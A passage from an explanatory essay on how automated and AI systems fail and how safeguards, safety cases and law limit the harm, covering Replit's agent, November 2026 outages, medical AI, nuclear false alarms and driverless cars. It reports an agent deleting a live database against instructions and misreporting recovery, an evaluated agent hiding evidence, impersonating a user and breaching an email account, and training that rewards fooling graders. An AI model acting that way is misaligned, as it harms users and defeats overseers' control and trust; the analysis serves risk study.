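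AI agents built on language models bring a different danger, because they can use whatever computer systems their users connect them to. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit when it deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no more changes. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit responded by separating the databases that its agents use for development from live ones. This is consistent with Leveson's approach, because it limits what the agent can do rather than relying on it to follow instructions.

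Nobody was hurt, and Lemkin got his data back. The deletion is limited evidence of what could happen at power stations, because engineers there usually keep the control network separate from office computers.

### The outages of November 2026

A run of computer failures in November 2026 made many people wonder whether AI was already causing widespread trouble. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, lists failures at Microsoft on 11 November, the FAA on the 13th, JPMorgan Chase on the 16th, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency on the 17th. The US government said it had "zero" indication that the outages shared a cause or that attackers were behind them. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix and said AI had not caused its outage.

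The NSA's case is indirectly connected to AI. AI tools had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and organisations were rushing to patch them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some NSA systems did "not come back up" after this patching. If so, the AI worked correctly and the harm came from the rush to fix what it had found, though leaving the flaws open would also have been risky.

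In *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, the journalist Whittaker (2026) blames decades of underinvestment in ageing systems and writes that a big outage is almost never a cyberattack. The FAA failure fits that description well. It halted flights across the country for more than four hours, the longest such halt since September 2001, and the explanations so far involve routers and cables rather than AI.

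According to the Associated Press's *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), technicians tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October and came back on 13 November. The fibre-optic line had a flaw, and the router was hard to configure. FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress that a technician eventually "forced it through". This flooded a backup copper line with messages, and the flood spread across the network. Radar and radio signals became unreliable in 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights.

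The companies involved describe the fault differently. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blames two types of router that could not work together. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that earlier in November, before L3Harris gave this explanation, the manufacturer of the new router said its device "functioned as it was configured by the installer". Both companies could be right, which would make the accident similar to the kind Leveson describes. L3Harris had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites, largely without interruptions, but the successful upgrades had not tested this combination of routers with a faulty line.

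The old equipment couldn't handle the flood of roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, though the FAA says the halt did not directly cause all of them. The halt was expensive but cautious, since aircraft at the gate can wait for the radar to recover. Aircraft already in the air had to keep flying while controllers dealt with intermittent signals.

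### Two learned systems in medicine

Medicine has better evidence about systems that learned from data. Epic Systems, the largest supplier of hospital records software in the United States, trained a tool on patient records to estimate which patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were using the tool before independent researchers published a large test of it.

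That test appeared in June 2021. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, a University of Michigan team examined nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The team excluded alerts that came after a clinician had already intervened, because these added no new information. Epic's information sheet gave the tool a score of 76 to 83 per cent, but the team measured 63 per cent. The score is the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it, so a coin toss would get 50 per cent.

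The tool performed worse in practice than the 63 per cent figure may suggest. It raised an alert in 6,971 of 38,455 hospital stays, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 in which the patient had sepsis. Only about one in eight patients who set off an alert had sepsis. Staff who receive that many false alarms may start to ignore the alerts, as Knight's staff ignored their emails.

One of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to patients, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A tool can predict those codes well without giving doctors an early warning. Like the designers of the speed planner that minimised only journey time, Epic's designers chose a quantity that was not quite the one that mattered.

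Later research suggests that the tool's accuracy also varies between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that it did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. This is distribution shift, and it affects the patients who most need a good warning. Epic has since released a new version that hospitals can train on their own records. According to TechTarget, Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, reviewed 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools and found only modest performance. The tests covered 2.3 million patients and were published up to August 2025.

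A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening had a much better result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared AI support with the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of the two methods between April 2021 and December 2022. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* explains that the AI had learned from earlier scans and sorted new ones by whether they needed one radiologist or two. The AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists still read every scan and decided which women to call back.

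Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 per cent without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms. The radiologists also had less reading to do with AI support.

The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. That is about 82 cases against 93. The trial shows that AI support was no worse on this measure, but not that it was better, because chance could easily produce a difference of 11 cases.

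These figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it, a difference of 76. But the AI group had only 11 fewer cancers found between screenings. Doctors might have found some of the remaining extra cancers at the next screening anyway, and some may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm. The cancers found between screenings were also less often of the dangerous kinds in the AI group, which is encouraging. A longer follow-up would show whether fewer women die.

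The two sets of results are not directly comparable. The Michigan team measured the sepsis tool's scores alone, while the Swedish trial measured radiologists and AI working together, so the trial can't show how the AI would do without radiologists.

### How these sectors compare with driving

| Sector | Time to prevent harm | Can people undo the harm? | Who can intervene? | Public statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
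| Driverless cars | Often about a second | Not a serious injury | Nobody inside; remote staff are usually too late | Good for Waymo, poor for most others |
| Trading | Milliseconds for one trade, minutes for a huge loss | Partly, by cancelling trades or paying compensation | Staff who can disconnect the system | Poor, because firms seldom publish their errors |
| Airliners | Seconds to minutes | No | Two trained pilots | Very good for crashes |
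| Hospital tools | Hours for sepsis, months for cancer | Often, if someone notices in time | Doctors and nurses | Excellent from trials, patchy elsewhere |
| Power grids | Less than a second to over an hour | Power returns, but some damage is permanent | Control-room staff, if the failure is slow enough | Good for blackouts, poor for software's part in them |

Driving gives people the least chance to correct a mistake that can kill. A trading program acts faster than a car, but its losses build up over time. If Knight's losses had grown at a constant rate, disconnecting SMARS after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million. A car that fails to brake for a pedestrian does its full damage at once. But a car can often reduce the danger by stopping, which an aircraft in flight can't do.

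More time doesn't help much if people don't know what is wrong. The Lion Air pilots had several minutes and the right switches within reach, and Knight's engineers had 45 minutes. Doctors are in a better position because they can examine the patient or order another test without having to work out why the software gave its answer.

Unlike every study of Waymo's safety, the Swedish trial assigned women at random, so its two groups differed only by chance. Studies that compare Waymo with human drivers have to adjust for the roads and areas where each drives. A taxi company with both driverless and human-driven cars could assign rides at random too. At Waymo's estimated injury rates, half a million five-mile rides in each group would produce about nine injury crashes with human drivers and two with driverless cars, not counting crashes while the cars drive without passengers.

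## How large a disaster could error alone cause?

Knight Capital's faulty program lost about $10 million for every minute it ran. When a fault does damage at a steady rate, the total is:

total harm = harm per minute × minutes until someone stops it

Some people think the harm from error alone is limited, because damage attracts attention and somebody switches the system off, which ends the losses. This argument is weaker if the system can plan to avoid being stopped, or if it does all its damage before anyone can react.

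### A fault and an adversary

MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic trim system, followed the same rule on every flight to decide when to push the nose down. It could not falsify the flight data, try a new method when the pilots countered it, or interfere with Boeing's redesign. A capable planner with a harmful objective might hide what it was doing, adapt when people blocked it, and resist correction, as Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot does when it stops people from unplugging it.

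Safeguards also work better against random faults than against adversaries. Suppose three independent checks each miss one dangerous command in 100. A random fault will get past all three about once in a million. An adversary that can study the checks will look for a command that all three miss, and if it finds one, it may succeed on every attempt. Players apparently missed a blind spot in the Go program KataGo for years, but a program trained to beat KataGo exploited it and won nearly every game.

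Looking for a fault doesn't make it harder to find. Some faults still go undetected for a long time, like the bug that silenced the alarms in Ohio in 2003, and some survive an attempted repair, as Waymo's trouble with school buses did.

### Christiano's warning

Writers who fear an AI takeover therefore worry more about goal-directed planning than about ordinary error. One of them is Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to Wells's *Driverless* (2026). He was describing a world run by AI systems pursuing goals, where a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the odds at "something like a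 coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview published the following week, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent.

His reason is that developers reward a model in training for a high score, which it can get either by doing the job or by fooling whoever grades it. If fooling the grader scores better, training strengthens that behaviour. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports an example Christiano gave from a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When people got in its way, it hid evidence of what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to support its request, and broke into the email of the person who maintained the code. A simple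 bug would have repeated the same request or stopped.

The example is good evidence that an agent can deceive people and change its methods to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that one could overpower a government. Christiano's percentages are his own judgement, since there have been no takeovers from which to calculate a rate. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also thinks companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, a view he admits is not widely held.

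Christiano told his audience that the most likely cause of death for most of them was an "AI accident". He describes a takeover that nobody intends, in which developers reward the wrong behaviour by mistake and so produce a system that acts like an adversary. How large a disaster error alone could cause therefore depends on whether people find this kind of mistake while they can still retrain the system or switch it off.

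### When correction comes too late

A car that fails to brake does its damage before anyone can intervene, but it can hit only the people near it. The harm can be much larger when the same mistake happens in many places at once. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start normally, and staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

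A driverless fleet could have a similar problem. A larger fleet reveals a fault sooner, but it also injures more people during each hour the company takes to stop it. Suppose a new fault injures one person per million miles, and the company needs ten injuries to recognise the pattern and another day to stop its cars. At Waymo's 4 million miles a week, the first ten injuries would take about two and a half weeks, and the extra day would add less than one more on average. If driverless cars did a tenth of all American driving, or about 330 billion miles a year, the first ten injuries would take 16 minutes, and the cars would injure about 900 more people during the day it took to stop them.

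The worst kind of shared fault would affect every car at the same moment, perhaps when a particular date arrives. If it disabled the brakes of a million moving cars, and one car in 100 killed one person, 10,000 people would die before the company could respond. These numbers are invented for illustration. A backup braking system that didn't share the fault would prevent most of the deaths.

### False alarms of nuclear attack

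Nuclear weapons are the most extreme case, because nobody can undo a nuclear strike and leaders may have only minutes to decide. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had to judge whether the attack was real.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstruct the probable cause in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. A Soviet satellite was watching for the infrared light of rocket exhaust. Its designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from the Earth. That night the sun lined up with the satellite and a missile base in Montana, and high clouds above the base probably reflected sunlight towards the satellite. The reflections looked like rocket exhaust, and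 different clouds produced different "launches". The Soviet Union had added the satellites to its command system only that year, so it had little experience of such effects.

Petrov decided the alarm was false because he believed the United States would start a war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles. He was reasoning about what an enemy would be trying to achieve, which the software could not do. The Soviet Union later added a satellite to monitor the same missile fields from a different angle, much as Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors.

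Petrov's reasoning wouldn't have helped with an American false alarm in November 1979, which eventually showed 2,200 missiles. Software for simulating a Soviet attack had somehow fed its data into the live warning display. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) quotes an account by Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, in which the president's national security adviser was a minute away from calling Jimmy Carter when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. Carter would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

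The common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is probably an exaggeration. Several levels of command above him would also have assessed the alarm, and Soviet forces seem to have planned to wait for nuclear explosions on their own territory before launching. Forden and colleagues call the launch arrangements of the time unclear.

In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip replaced zeros with 2s in American messages about the number of incoming missiles. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a blog post by the arms control researcher Pavel Podvig, describes the response. Duty officers had direct satellite and radar data showing no attack, but bomber crews still started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Three days later, after technicians had set out to reproduce the error, it recurred and the crews started their engines again. Podvig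 concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything", because officers follow checklists written by people who expect an attack.

None of these four alarms led to a launch, but four cases are weak statistical evidence of safety. If they were a fair sample, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the chance that such an alarm leads to a launch would be 53 per cent. The true chance was probably far lower, because other sensors and officers could contradict the display.

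### Who decides to launch?

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision itself. Under an American law passed the following month, AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear order requires human action. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea joined neither international statement, and neither is a treaty that other countries can verify.

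The Soviet Union developed a partly automatic system called Perimeter in the 1980s. If it lost contact with Soviet leaders and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that transmitted firing orders to the country's nuclear missiles. According to the National Security Archive, only Russian records could show how the system has changed since.

Even if humans control the launch decision, AI could affect the warnings that leaders receive. The United States is modernising its nuclear command system, and its early warning is already semi-automated, according to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. AI could improve how the system processes and checks warnings. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI could also speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with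 information. Both the benefit and the risks are plausible. Software that compared more sensors might have dismissed the 1983 alarm sooner, but officers may find it harder to question a fluent, mistaken assessment than a screen full of 2s.

The treaties that limit nuclear weapons have also weakened. New START, which capped American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless suggests that countries may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear forces than on other nuclear questions.

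### Will dangerous uses spread slowly?

Outside the military, an error can't cause a disaster until somebody gives the system enough control. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that handing over that much control will usually take decades in safety-critical work. Like Marcus, they consider power more important than intelligence. They expect organisations to withhold power until a system has proved reliable in less important tasks.

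Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the self-driving car. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned superhuman chess in a few hours by playing itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their mistakes can kill, so companies could expand road testing only in small steps. Regulation also slows adoption, and Narayanan and Kapoor think careless companies tend to lose out in the market. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence, while Waymo, which they consider more cautious, became the leader.

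Robotaxi use has grown quickly since then. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2024 and 271 million by the end of June 2026. But Waymo's 4 million miles a week are still only about one in every 16,000 miles that Americans drive. Even if its mileage doubled every year, Waymo would need more than ten years to reach a tenth of today's total. The argument also fits China's response to the Wuhan stoppage, where regulators paused new licences after a fleet failed. So far, robotaxis support the prediction of slow adoption, although a single city can change much faster than a country.

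AI agents, which were almost unknown in 2019, are a harder test. Companies can give an agent access to a live database without anything like a vehicle permit, and Replit's agent deleted one in 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it.

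A doctor who consults a chatbot still makes the decision, so that figure doesn't show that AI controls treatment. Such surveys also show little about how many agents can change important systems without approval. But they do show that people can start using AI for serious work without the long institutional process that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

One of their own examples, Epic's sepsis tool, also raises doubts. They cite it as a reason for caution because its designers trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor suspected an infection. Yet hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool without waiting for a large independent test, so the difficulty of testing a complex model doesn't always stop people from using it.

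Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss, and their argument excludes military AI. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they add that attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption therefore offers some protection against accidents in ordinary industries but little against deliberate misuse.

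### From one injury to mass death

Some feared AI disasters would require more than an error. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* points out that a specialised biological model could help someone make a weapon, but that person would have to intend harm. The table leaves out deliberate misuse. "Documented" means the harm has happened, and "conjecture" means it hasn't.

| Harm | Is error enough? | Access needed | Precedent | Status |
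|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person injured or killed | Yes | A powerful machine near people | Uber, 2018; Cruise, 2023 | Documented |
| Hundreds of millions of dollars lost | Yes | Permission to trade without a working limit | Knight Capital, 2012 | Documented |
| Hundreds of people killed | Yes, if nobody corrects it in time | An airliner's flight controls | Two 737 MAX crashes, 346 deaths | Documented |
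| Millions of people or computers lose service | Yes, often combined with other failures | A grid's alarms, or software on millions of computers | Ohio, 2003; CrowdStrike, 2024 | Documented |
| Data lost from most consumer devices | Probably | Power to delete files on nearly all of them | None on this scale; Replit's agent deleted one database | Conjecture |
| Thousands of people killed at once | Possibly | The brakes of a huge fleet, with no independent backup | None | Conjecture |
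| Millions killed in a nuclear war | Possibly, if leaders believe a false warning | Nuclear warning or launch systems | False alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983, but no launch | Alarms documented; war conjecture |
| Humanity loses control to AI | Only if an error in training produces a capable planner | Broad access to computers, money and infrastructure | None | Conjecture |

All the documented cases larger than a single injury or death involved fixed-rule software. No learned system has caused a comparable disaster, perhaps partly because people have given such systems little control so far.

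## What stops a machine's errors from harming people?

The simplest protection is to keep a machine out of situations it can't handle. Engineers call the conditions in which a self-driving car is permitted to operate its operational design domain, which can include roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A robotaxi company can enforce these limits through its maps and dispatch software, so a car never receives a route outside them.

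### Limits on where and when a system may act

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It was still working on a permanent software repair when it filed the recall in May.

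A limit of this kind works only if someone predicts where the danger will be. A burst water main can flood a road on a dry day, when a limit based on weather wouldn't apply. A limit can also end too early, as Waymo's trouble with motorway construction shows. According to NHTSA, the company restricted motorway driving after the first incidents, in Phoenix, until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. Those measures evidently didn't cover the cones in the San Francisco Bay Area a month later.

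Limits are weaker still when a company relies on the driver to follow them. Tesla said in its manual that Autosteer, the steering part of its Autopilot driver assistance, was for motorways, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. In 2017, after a fatal crash in Florida, the NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla continued to rely on drivers to decide where to use Autosteer.

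### Checks and fallbacks

Even within its operating limits, a car can plan a dangerous path, so engineers often add an independent check. A complicated program proposes a path, and a much simpler one rejects it if it comes too close to an obstacle. Because the checker doesn't have to plan the path, it can be simple enough for engineers to inspect every rule in it. But it needs its own sensors and detection software, because otherwise both programs would miss any pedestrian the shared system missed.

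False alarms limit how sensitive a car's emergency-braking checker can be. Suppose the car's planner misses a real emergency once every 100,000 miles, and the checker brakes hard for no reason once every 1,000 miles. Even if the checker catches every emergency the planner misses, 100 of its 101 hard stops will be unnecessary, and each one could cause a rear-end collision. Engineers can make the checker less sensitive, but then it will miss some emergencies.

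When a car can't safely continue, its usual fallback is to stop, which is fairly safe on a quiet street. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², they need about 25 metres to stop from 11 m/s (25 mph) and about 109 metres from 30 m/s (67 mph). If a bend on a motorway hides the stationary car until a driver travelling at 67 mph is 80 metres away, that driver will hit it at about 45 mph. A car that stops on a level crossing or across the exit of a fire station creates a hazard even in slow traffic.

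*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of Waymo cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing during the city's power cut in December 2025. Waymo later directed its fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Pulling over keeps the road clear, but the car must keep driving while something is wrong. The Cruise taxi that dragged a woman along the road was trying to pull over. Whether a car should stop or pull over depends on where it is and who is near it, and the original fault may have left the software wrong about both.

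An earthquake could be harder to handle than a power cut because it might also damage roads and the phone network. Koopman, quoted in a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis, said regulators would be "derelict" if they didn't require some proof that companies could handle an earthquake. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars, which helps when a firefighter has time to move one. In July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to set national standards for keeping automated vehicles out of the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Maxwell (2026), in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*, links the bill to Waymo cars that had delayed emergency crews and made large traffic jams worse.

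### Why people are poor supervisors

Many companies rely on a person to catch the software's errors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem with this in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about control rooms and flight decks. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. The operator then gets little practice, yet has to take over when something unusual happens and the job needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

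She also pointed out that people can't stay attentive for long when very little happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and respond whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half hour and more than 25 per cent in each half hour after that. The Uber operator who was streaming a television show on a phone in 2018 had a similar job.

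Drivers who are supervising an automated car can fail to prevent a crash even when they are watching the road. In "Automation Expectation Mismatch" (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo told 76 drivers to supervise a car that appeared to drive itself almost perfectly on a test track. After about half an hour, the car failed to avoid an obstacle in its lane, either a stationary car or a large bag. Twenty-one drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it because they expected the car to avoid it, so a camera that checks drivers' eyes would not have detected the problem.

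A driver who does respond also needs time. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control at 70 mph when there was no emergency. The median time was 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds, enough for a car at that speed to travel 800 metres. People react faster when the request is urgent. A review of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) found an average of about 2.7 seconds. But after taking the wheel, drivers in a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

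NHTSA found the same weakness on public roads when it investigated Tesla's Autopilot. It had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed the investigation in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. The hazard was visible for five seconds or more in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. The agency also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system seemed to play a part.

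Tesla judged attention mainly by whether the driver was applying some force to the steering wheel. NHTSA considered this too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars and added more warnings through a software update. NHTSA opened a second investigation the following April because cars with the update were still crashing. The crash counts show that many drivers failed to do what Tesla's design relied on them to do. Determining whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it would require comparable mileage.

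The problem has continued since Autopilot's early years. In March 2026 the NTSB blamed two fatal crashes on drivers who had relied too heavily on driver assistance, according to a review of American vehicle regulation by Inside Global Tech (2026). The board asked NHTSA to write safety rules for such systems, but NHTSA had not replied by late June.

### The safety case

Each barrier has known weaknesses, so a company needs to show that the barriers together are good enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Three documents describe what a safety case for an automated car should contain.

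UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the whole product, including its maintenance and updates. The company has to state its safety claims and support each one with evidence. It also has to address each item on long lists of hazards and common mistakes, or explain why the item doesn't apply. Independent assessors check the argument, and the company must keep measuring whether its assumptions hold on the road. The standard doesn't set a required number of test miles or a maximum crash rate.

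ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, either because the design is inadequate or because people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. Engineers following the standard look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun shining into a camera. They redesign the system to handle the dangerous situations they know about and keep testing to find others. They must then argue that the remaining risk is reasonable.

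ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this work and ISO 26262's treatment of malfunctions to software that learns. It requires engineers to set safety requirements for the learned component, show that its training and test data represent the conditions in which it will operate, and monitor it after release. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs.

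A short invented example shows how an argument can fail:

- Claim: the car will not drive into water too deep to cross.
- Evidence: its sensors detected the water in all 500 test runs.
- Gap: the tests measured detection, and the claim is about stopping.

The Waymo car that encountered the flood in April would have passed these tests because it detected the water, but it still drove on. By the 3/*n* rule, 500 successes are also consistent with a detection failure rate of up to 0.6 per cent, and that limit applies only to floods like those in the tests.

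A company that writes its own safety case may also assume from the start that its system is safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that caused the fire, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long record must be safe. An independent assessor is useful only if willing to reject that kind of assumption.

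### American law

Carmakers in the United States certify for themselves that a car meets federal safety standards, and they don't need government approval before selling it. NHTSA can investigate and require a recall if it finds a defect. The standards mostly concern equipment. In June 2026 the agency proposed to drop the requirement for a hand or foot brake control in cars that no human will ever drive. These cars would still have to stop within the same distance, but Inside Global Tech notes that NHTSA treats whether the software brakes when it should as "an independent question".

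The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, learns about driving software mainly from crashes. It has required companies to report them since 2021. Under the current order, companies must report the more serious crashes within five days and other crashes of driverless systems monthly, according to the agency. These reports can lead to investigations. In May 2026, crash reports from Texas prompted an investigation of Avride, a driverless-car company whose vehicles had trouble changing lanes and responding to objects that partly blocked the lane.

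However, the data have gaps and errors. NHTSA says companies have sometimes reported driver assistance as a driverless system, and the reverse. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports objects that the agency no longer requires companies to report a crash in which a car using driver assistance needs a tow, if nobody died or went to hospital, no airbag opened and the car hit no pedestrian or cyclist. Such crashes are less serious, but they could reveal a fault before it kills someone.

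Congress has considered two bills that would make safety cases compulsory. The SELF DRIVE Act would set federal standards for driverless cars, override state laws on them and allow cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House subcommittee approved it 12 to 11 in February 2026, and Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026) describes the split over state powers. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that federal vehicle standards must use objective terms. A stopping distance is easy to specify objectively, but two competent engineers can read the same safety case and disagree. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, quoted by Smart Cities Dive, objected that the draft would require companies to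 write safety cases but wouldn't routinely require them to submit the documents to anyone.

The BUILD America 250 Act, a large transport funding bill, would regulate driverless lorries. A House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May, according to Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show that their lorries are at least as safe as those with human drivers. Vehicles carrying hazardous materials or mainly children would need a person on board. To limit fatigue among remote supervisors, time spent monitoring a lorry would count towards the legal limit on driving hours. To avoid overloading them, an expert committee would recommend how many vehicles one person may supervise, but neither measure would address boredom.

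The bill was still before Congress on 18 November 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Campaigners want it abandoned, partly because they think it would put untested vehicles on the road too quickly. Rick Larsen, who will probably chair the committee after the midterm elections, has said that he won't start over. Until Congress passes a law, each state decides whether and how driverless vehicles may operate on its roads. In June the United States supported a United Nations regulation on automated driving, but the regulation has no legal force in the country unless NHTSA writes its own rule.

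### The European Union and Britain

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats AI as "high-risk" if it is a safety component in certain products that need outside inspection, such as lifts and medical devices. Safety components used to manage road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity are also high-risk. Suppliers must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of training data, keep logs, and meet requirements for accuracy and robustness. They must also design the system so that people can oversee and stop it, and the Act mentions the tendency to trust a machine too much.

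These duties will start on 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for products. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments delayed them from August 2026 and August 2027. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates under separate vehicle law. Authorities must approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and the European Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for vehicles that use AI.

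The EU's new product liability rules count software as a product and apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A court can presume a defect if the case is so technical that the injured person would find it excessively difficult to prove one, but the person must still show that a defect is likely. This could matter a great deal when the evidence lies in millions of learned numbers that only the manufacturer can examine.

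Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter standard than the American lorry bill. It requires the government's safety principles to aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which excludes drunk and reckless ones. If drink or speeding plays a part in more than half of serious crashes, as the rough estimate for Waymo's cities implies, a fleet that only matched the average driver would have more than twice as many serious crashes as the British standard allows.

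The Act also makes a company responsible for how each approved vehicle drives. A person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but may have to take over when the car signals. The takeover experiments suggest that the car should give that person much more than a few seconds' notice. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from the manufacturer. The government has planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, so courts have yet to decide what "careful and competent" requires of software.

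### Dividing the blame: Benavides v. Tesla

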